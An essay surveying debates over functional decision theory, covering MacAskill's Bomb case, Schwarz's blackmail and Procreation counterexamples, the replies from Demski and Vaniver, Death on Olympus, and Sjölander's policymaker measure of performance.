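In their "mechanical blackmail", the blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Fiona refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly never starts the program.

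Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability e. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. (They also write that Fiona would pay at 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%.) By the same reasoning, if Schwarz's victim follows FDT and values avoiding ruin at $1,000,000, he will refuse to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million.

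These thresholds make FDT's advice less reckless than Schwarz makes it sound, but they don't answer his complaint. If Fiona holds the letter, the unlikely error has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she then knows the blackmailer was wrong about her, and that she refuses anyway and loses $1,000,000. It seems strange that she still gives weight to how unlikely the error was.

One defender, dxu, tried to explain this in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many supporters of FDT write, and Schwarz answered the comment on his blog. dxu argued that the person being blackmailed could be a hypothetical version of you that the blackmailer is considering, since the case doesn't stipulate that it is the real you. Your decision whether to pay would then settle which it is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. That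 seems right. A blackmailer may well ask what you would do, but it doesn't follow that someone in her hypothetical scenario is wondering whether to pay.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns the complaint into a general principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent to take the act with the most utility when she is certain which state she is in and how much utility each act would give her. MacAskill thinks she doesn't need any form of expected utility theory to see this.

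The principle is what dominance reduces to when there is only one state, and it is harder to reject than causal dominance. In the case Spencer and Wells used to cast doubt on causal dominance, the agent does best to take a $40 envelope because she doesn't know which box holds the $100. If she could see which box held it, she would take that box instead.

In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She has left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will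 ever predict your actions again.

CDT and EDT imply that you should take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you should take Left, because if your function's output were Left, the simulation would also have chosen Left, so there would have been no bomb in the box and you would have saved $100.

Whether FDT recommends Left depends on how bad you think it is to burn to death. Suppose avoiding it is worth D dollars to you. If your output is Left, you burn with probability 10⁻²⁴, for an expected loss of D × 10⁻²⁴. If your output is Right, you almost certainly lose $100. FDT therefore recommends Left only if D is less than about $10²⁶, a figure that *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, a defence of FDT, also gives. Few people could consistently set D any higher, since they accept far greater risks of death for much less than $100. So MacAskill is right that FDT recommends Left to nearly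 everyone.

This calculation assumes that the predictor modelled your response to the bomb and the note, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulation saw an empty Left box instead, it would have taken Left for free, whatever you would do on seeing a bomb. The bomb in front of you would then result from a rare mistake unrelated to your present choice, and FDT would agree that you should take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* supplies the missing detail by stipulating that the predictor asked what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. On its account, FDT still takes Left.

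One commenter on MacAskill's critique suspected that the example relies on our poor grasp of tiny probabilities. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, even though the gamble is a good one, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes the example less horrible but just as puzzling. FDT then takes Left whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 9%, so an agent who can see the fine in Left still chooses to lose $1,000 rather than $100.

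### Is the agent like a gambler who has lost?

Demski replied to MacAskill that criticising FDT for its choice in Bomb is like criticising a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds because it happened to lose. He judges a choice by its prior expected utility, the expected utility it had before the agent saw anything. The commenter Vaniver similarly argued that it would be unfair to call people foolish for boarding a plane that crashed, because they couldn't have known it would. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) adopts this reply and stresses that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there.

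Both comparisons get the order of events wrong. The gambler bet before the dice fell and the passengers boarded before the crash, but in Bomb you know the result before you choose a box. Taking the box with the bomb is more like learning at the gate that this plane will crash and boarding it because flying is usually safe.

Demski's more careful version treats Bomb as a game with one player. A strategy assigns an action to every point the player might reach, including the point where she sees a bomb. The strategy with the highest expected utility includes taking Left there. CDT also requires each choice to be best for a player who has actually reached that point. This version doesn't require the agent to suppose anything logically impossible, which is an advantage over FDT's official account. It also makes the disagreement clear, since Guaranteed Payoffs is a special case of the requirement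 that Demski drops. But it doesn't explain why someone who has reached the bomb should care about the value of the whole strategy.

Vaniver's other example doesn't depend on a rare event. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, their $2 against your $1. If you win, they pay only if they predict that you would have paid had you lost. You call heads, and the coin lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar. But people who would pay when they lose gain ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on average, while people who wouldn't pay gain nothing.

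The coin bet also shows how much FDT requires of the agent. In the transparent Newcomb problem, what she sees depends on a prediction of her choice, but how the coin lands doesn't depend on her decision function. To have a reason to pay, she must care how she would have done if the coin had landed heads, even though she knows it landed tails. Vaniver accepted that this step needs justification, and that the case for it "hasn't been as compelling as I'd like it to be".

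Several commenters objected that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It does, since the agent in the city knows exactly what paying will cost her. One commenter asked how anyone who follows the principle could make a credible promise. MacAskill distinguishes the best act from the best kind of person to be, so he can answer that it is good to be someone who pays the driver, even though paying is irrational. The objection therefore works only against people who think the act of paying is rational.

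It is a serious problem for them, because the cases have the same structure and differ mainly in their stakes. The table gives the loss that FDT recommends the agent accept in each case, given what she knows, and the error rate below which FDT recommends accepting it. The first two rows assume that the predictor is equally likely to err in either direction.

| | Loss the agent accepts | Error rate below which FDT accepts it |
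|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $1,000 | about 49.97% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | about 49.97% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $999,000 | 0.1% |
| Bomb | her life, to save $100 | about 1 in 100,000, if she values her life at $10 million |

Most people's intuitions seem to match the middle column, while FDT's verdicts match the right-hand one. A defender of FDT can say that people lose track of the odds when the loss is vivid, and a critic can say that we accept paying the driver only because $1,000 is a small sum and she has just saved our life.

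*The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* tries to keep Guaranteed Payoffs but apply it earlier. It holds that you make your decision twice, first in the predictor's head and then in front of the boxes, and that the principle should govern the first decision, when there is no bomb yet. But the principle applies only to an agent who is certain of the state, and at that point the predictor hasn't settled the state. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* answers that FDT confuses the decision procedure you would want to have with the rational choice. It argues that once you are facing the bomb, you have no reason to harm yourself for a benefit you are certain not to get.

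### An agent who cares only about herself

A commenter on MacAskill's critique who was otherwise sympathetic to FDT granted that one version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to it. In this version, the simulation also sees a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person, and you care only about yourself. If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, Left will kill you. You should therefore take Right.

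The commenter was writing about updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but presumed the point also applied to FDT. Updateless decision theory ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it can't represent this kind of selfishness. The commenter considered this a defect in a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values, but not in a theory for AI systems, which needn't have them.

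Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answered that she hadn't bound herself, and that, given her values, it was now rational for her to take Right. The other person agreed.

Before she looks, even a selfish person prefers the policy of taking Left, because it will almost certainly save her $100. Her selfishness favours Right only because, once she has seen the bomb, she no longer cares how she would have fared if the box had been empty. Schwarz's blackmail victim and the two-boxer looking at a full box take the same attitude. If that attitude is permissible, FDT's defenders can't argue that these agents are choosing badly by their own standards. To criticise them, the defenders need a reason to judge a choice by how well it does across all the situations the agent might have faced, including those she knows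 she isn't in.

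## Whether utility achieved is a better test than dominance

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) argue that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility, and they think their arguments about precommitment and the value of information depend on it. They write that anyone would therefore be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. If some other theory were correct, they add, parents would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

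Yudkowsky and Soares also use the argument to explain why philosophers came to rely on dominance. While CDT and EDT were the only candidates, philosophers couldn't use utility to choose between them, because EDT agents do better in Newcomb's problem and CDT agents do better in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent one-boxes and smokes, so she does as well as the better of the two in each problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody needs dominance as a tiebreaker any more.

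In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz sets out the standard two-boxer response. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers tend to do better, but deny that this is because one-boxers make better choices.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Causalists say one-boxers get rich because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems do. They imagine a predictor who pays only people who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. These people get rich, but that is no reason to copy them, since we know from other problems that their rule is bad. But causalists can't explain away the one-boxers' money by assuming that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the question in dispute.

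Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone she expects to take only that box, regardless of which theory they follow or how they reach their decision. A predictor who scanned an agent's brain and punished him for following CDT would be treating him unfairly. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

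This restriction rules out the easiest counterexamples. In a June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that FDT agents would do badly under a government that tortured them, and that even in the actual world academic philosophers will think them silly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that you can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory, so such worlds don't help us choose between theories. That is correct, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way.

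Settling this would require a definition of fairness, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal one. In a footnote, they imagine someone who owns a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while a CDT agent might win. The game seems unfair to Fiona even though its outcome depends only on behaviour. They would rather compare her result with a CDT agent's result in a game that uses a copy of him instead. But they don't know how, in general, to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

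### Richer on average, poorer in front of every box

Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about 99 of each.

| | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers whether the box is full or empty, but much worse overall, because 99 of the one-boxers find a full box and only one of the two-boxers does. Schwarz thinks we should compare how agents do in the same situation, however they got there. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He accepts that FDT agents often do better if we also count which situations each kind of agent tends to meet, as an engineer might when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. He admits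 he can't prove that his measure is the right one.

Neither measure is neutral, because the first two columns repeat the dominance argument and the last column is the expected utility calculation that leads FDT and EDT agents to one-box.

Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the definition of a fair problem, because the two sides disagree about what an outcome "depends on". If dependence is evidential, EDT will often beat FDT. A causalist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

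A more neutral definition may be that a problem is fair if the agent's payoff is determined by what she does in it and what someone predicted she would do in it. This leaves open whether the prediction depends on the decision, so a causalist could accept it as a description of a class of problems but still ask why success in that class should decide which theory is correct.

### Problems in which FDT agents do worse

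In Schwarz's main counterexample, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not have had you.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 80 and not existing 0. Having children gives you 80. Let c be the chance that you wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having children. Not having them then gives you (1 − c) × 100. An FDT agent therefore has children if c is above 20%, and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father takes her own existence as given, has no children and is happy.

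One commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the two agents face different problems. If the FDT agent's function recommended against having children, she might never have been born, while the CDT agent can decide against having children without risking her existence. Defenders of FDT would rather compare agents whose fathers followed the same theory as they do. The CDT agent's father would then probably have had no children, so she would not exist.

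Another commenter argued that the case is inconsistent, because the father had no such reason to have children unless his own existence depended on the same decision. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. The first objection is stronger, but it requires a different problem for each theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't yet carry out that kind of conversion in general.

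A case that Schwarz developed from another comment raises the same issue without unborn children. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She paid $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would require Fred to return the $9, which amused her. Otherwise she would have paid $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares the $11 he would have left with $10 and returns the $9, whereas if he follows CDT he keeps the whole $20. Alice needn't know or care which theory Fred follows, so it is hard to say she is punishing him for his theory.

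Schwarz gives a simpler example, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes look the same, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes here. If the demon is right, people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

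Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a case like this and called it unfair, because the payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz finds the two cases "completely analogous", since each demon rewards people for a disposition. A causalist can recognise one difference between them, which is that the prediction in the original problem is about the choice you are now making. But a causalist has no reason to care about this difference, because you can't causally affect what is in the box in either case.

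A commenter on Schwarz's example replied that people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character, as in Newcomb's problem, while demons like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. Schwarz answered that this makes Newcomb-like problems common only if people care about little besides money or comfort, and that most of us also care about integrity, reputation and other people. He would rather build a CDT agent who cares about these things than a selfish agent who follows FDT. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

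### Judging acts and judging agents

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several meanings of getting the most utility. Sometimes they mean the utility an agent would get over her lifetime, sometimes her average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes how she would do in other possible worlds. He thinks they mostly mean the first, which is about which decision procedure is best to have.

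CDT and EDT are instead accounts of what makes an act right. MacAskill compares them with the rule that you win at chess by checkmating your opponent. Players also need advice on how to win, such as not bringing the queen out too early, but nobody treats that advice as a rival definition of winning.

He also doesn't think FDT is always the best procedure. His version of the daughter example is the most effective part of his reply. Suppose a long-dead predictor had filled the boxes. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, which would get her the extra $1,000 whatever he had seen. A loving parent's hopes therefore depend on what the parent knows. He adds that in practice the best procedure would be a set of rules of thumb, because no brain could do the calculations any of these theories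 requires.

MacAskill suggests that a causalist should judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal can be the right act even though the right sort of person would cooperate, for instance because others can tell what she is like. A causalist can likewise say that two-boxing is the right act but that a one-boxer is the right kind of agent to be, because being a one-boxer when the predictor examined you helped cause her to fill the box.

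This explains why one-boxers are rich without conceding that one-boxing is rational. But it leaves the causalist advising people to become agents who will then act wrongly, so CDT fails Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that a theory recommend its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite her decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems, though she would keep it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent would never want to switch in a fair problem.

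Self-endorsement is a weak test on its own, because bad theories can pass it. Someone who always chooses the option that comes first alphabetically would prefer alphabetical decision theory to causal, evidential or functional decision theory. The test does show that a causalist can't recommend CDT as a procedure for every future problem, but MacAskill has already given up that claim.

In the June 2026 discussion, one participant objected to how these comparisons treat commitments. A defender of FDT had described a case in which you would hire a worker only if you expected him not to steal. The participant asked why the worker could bind himself by deciding to follow FDT, but a CDT worker could not bind himself some other way. If both can commit before you decide, both will be honest and you will hire either. FDT then has an advantage only when the agent could not commit beforehand.

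### Expected utility before you learn anything

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski defines "the most utility" as the highest prior expected utility, the standard he had used to defend FDT's choice in Bomb. He has in mind updateless decision theory, which he regards as a more concrete version of the same approach. He also thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, so that we can judge them by how well they do across the whole process rather than only at the point where the story begins.

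MacAskill thinks this standard fails in ordinary cases. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado has the higher expected utility, yet you should obviously take the hummus.

Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, which are plans for how to respond to each thing you might learn. Suppose you were 70% confident that you would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 10 to you if it is the kind you prefer and 4 if it isn't.

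- Avocado whatever you learn: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- Whichever you turn out to prefer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

So even by your earlier beliefs, the best policy is to take hummus if you find that you prefer it, which answers the objection. In most situations, following the best policy leads to the same act as using everything you have learned. They lead to different acts in problems like Bomb, where your policy affects which situations you are likely to face.

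MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard. It is clearer than theirs, but it doesn't favour FDT over every form of CDT, since a causalist who chose a policy before the prediction would also choose to one-box.

### A dominated act that pays more

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares try to show that causal dominance gives bad advice even outside Newcomb's problem. In their Death on Olympus case, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will go there. If you are somewhere else, you live forever, which is worth $1,000 to you. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. These payoffs are from the conference version of the paper.

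| Your choice | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus is the worst choice in every column, so both cities causally dominate it. But Death is a perfect predictor, so you will certainly die wherever you go, and you get $500 if you climb Olympus and nothing if you go to either city. EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus, while CDT agents choose one of the cities.

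Climbing Olympus can do better even when Death's predictions are imperfect. If Death goes to the wrong place with probability e, a city is worth $1,000e on average and Olympus is worth $500(1 − e) − $1e, so climbing does better as long as Death is wrong less than about a third of the time.

Levinstein and Soares call climbing "optimal", but this assumes that you should compare what you will actually get after each choice. A causalist compares what you would get from each choice with Death's destination held fixed. Someone who accepts that kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem, even against a perfect predictor, can accept it here too. Still, her position is less comfortable than the two-boxer's. The two-boxer can be glad that she took both boxes whatever they held, while a CDT agent who rejects the $500 will go to Damascus or Aleppo and then wish she had gone to the other.

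The case therefore gives some reason to doubt causal dominance, as Spencer and Wells's envelope case does, but it doesn't show that FDT is correct. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Levinstein doesn't adopt FDT.

### What a policymaker would teach

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes judging a theory by how well off people would be on average if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, for example through education.

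This measure helps answer one of Bentham's Bulldog's arguments against FDT. He claims that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. But if a policymaker made everyone follow EDT, just as many people would have the lesion and get cancer. The only change would be that people lost the pleasure of smoking. EDT agents would be healthier than others only if people without the lesion were more likely to adopt EDT.

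In Newcomb's problem, which theory achieves more utility depends on how much the theory people follow changes the predictions. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a full box when everyone follows a one-boxing theory instead of a two-boxing one. The one-boxing theory gains Δ × $1,000,000 per person on average, while the two-boxing theory gains a guaranteed $1,000. Sjölander concludes that CDT does better than EDT if Δ is below the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger, here 0.1%, and worse if Δ is above it.

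If the predictor relies only on facts such as age, sex and education, which the policy doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT wins. If people's decision theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT wins. Sjölander doesn't discuss FDT's verdict, but an FDT agent would presumably two-box in the first case and one-box in the second, matching the winner both times. This supports FDT better than a comparison limited to examples that favour it.

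A causalist can accept the whole calculation, however, because the policymaker acts before the prediction, just like an agent who commits herself early.

Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by his measure whenever people's beliefs about the problem are correct and their theory affects their payoff only through the act they choose. A causalist could adopt the second condition as her own definition of a fair problem. Newcomb's problem fails it whenever Δ is above zero, because people's theory then also affects their payoff through the prediction.
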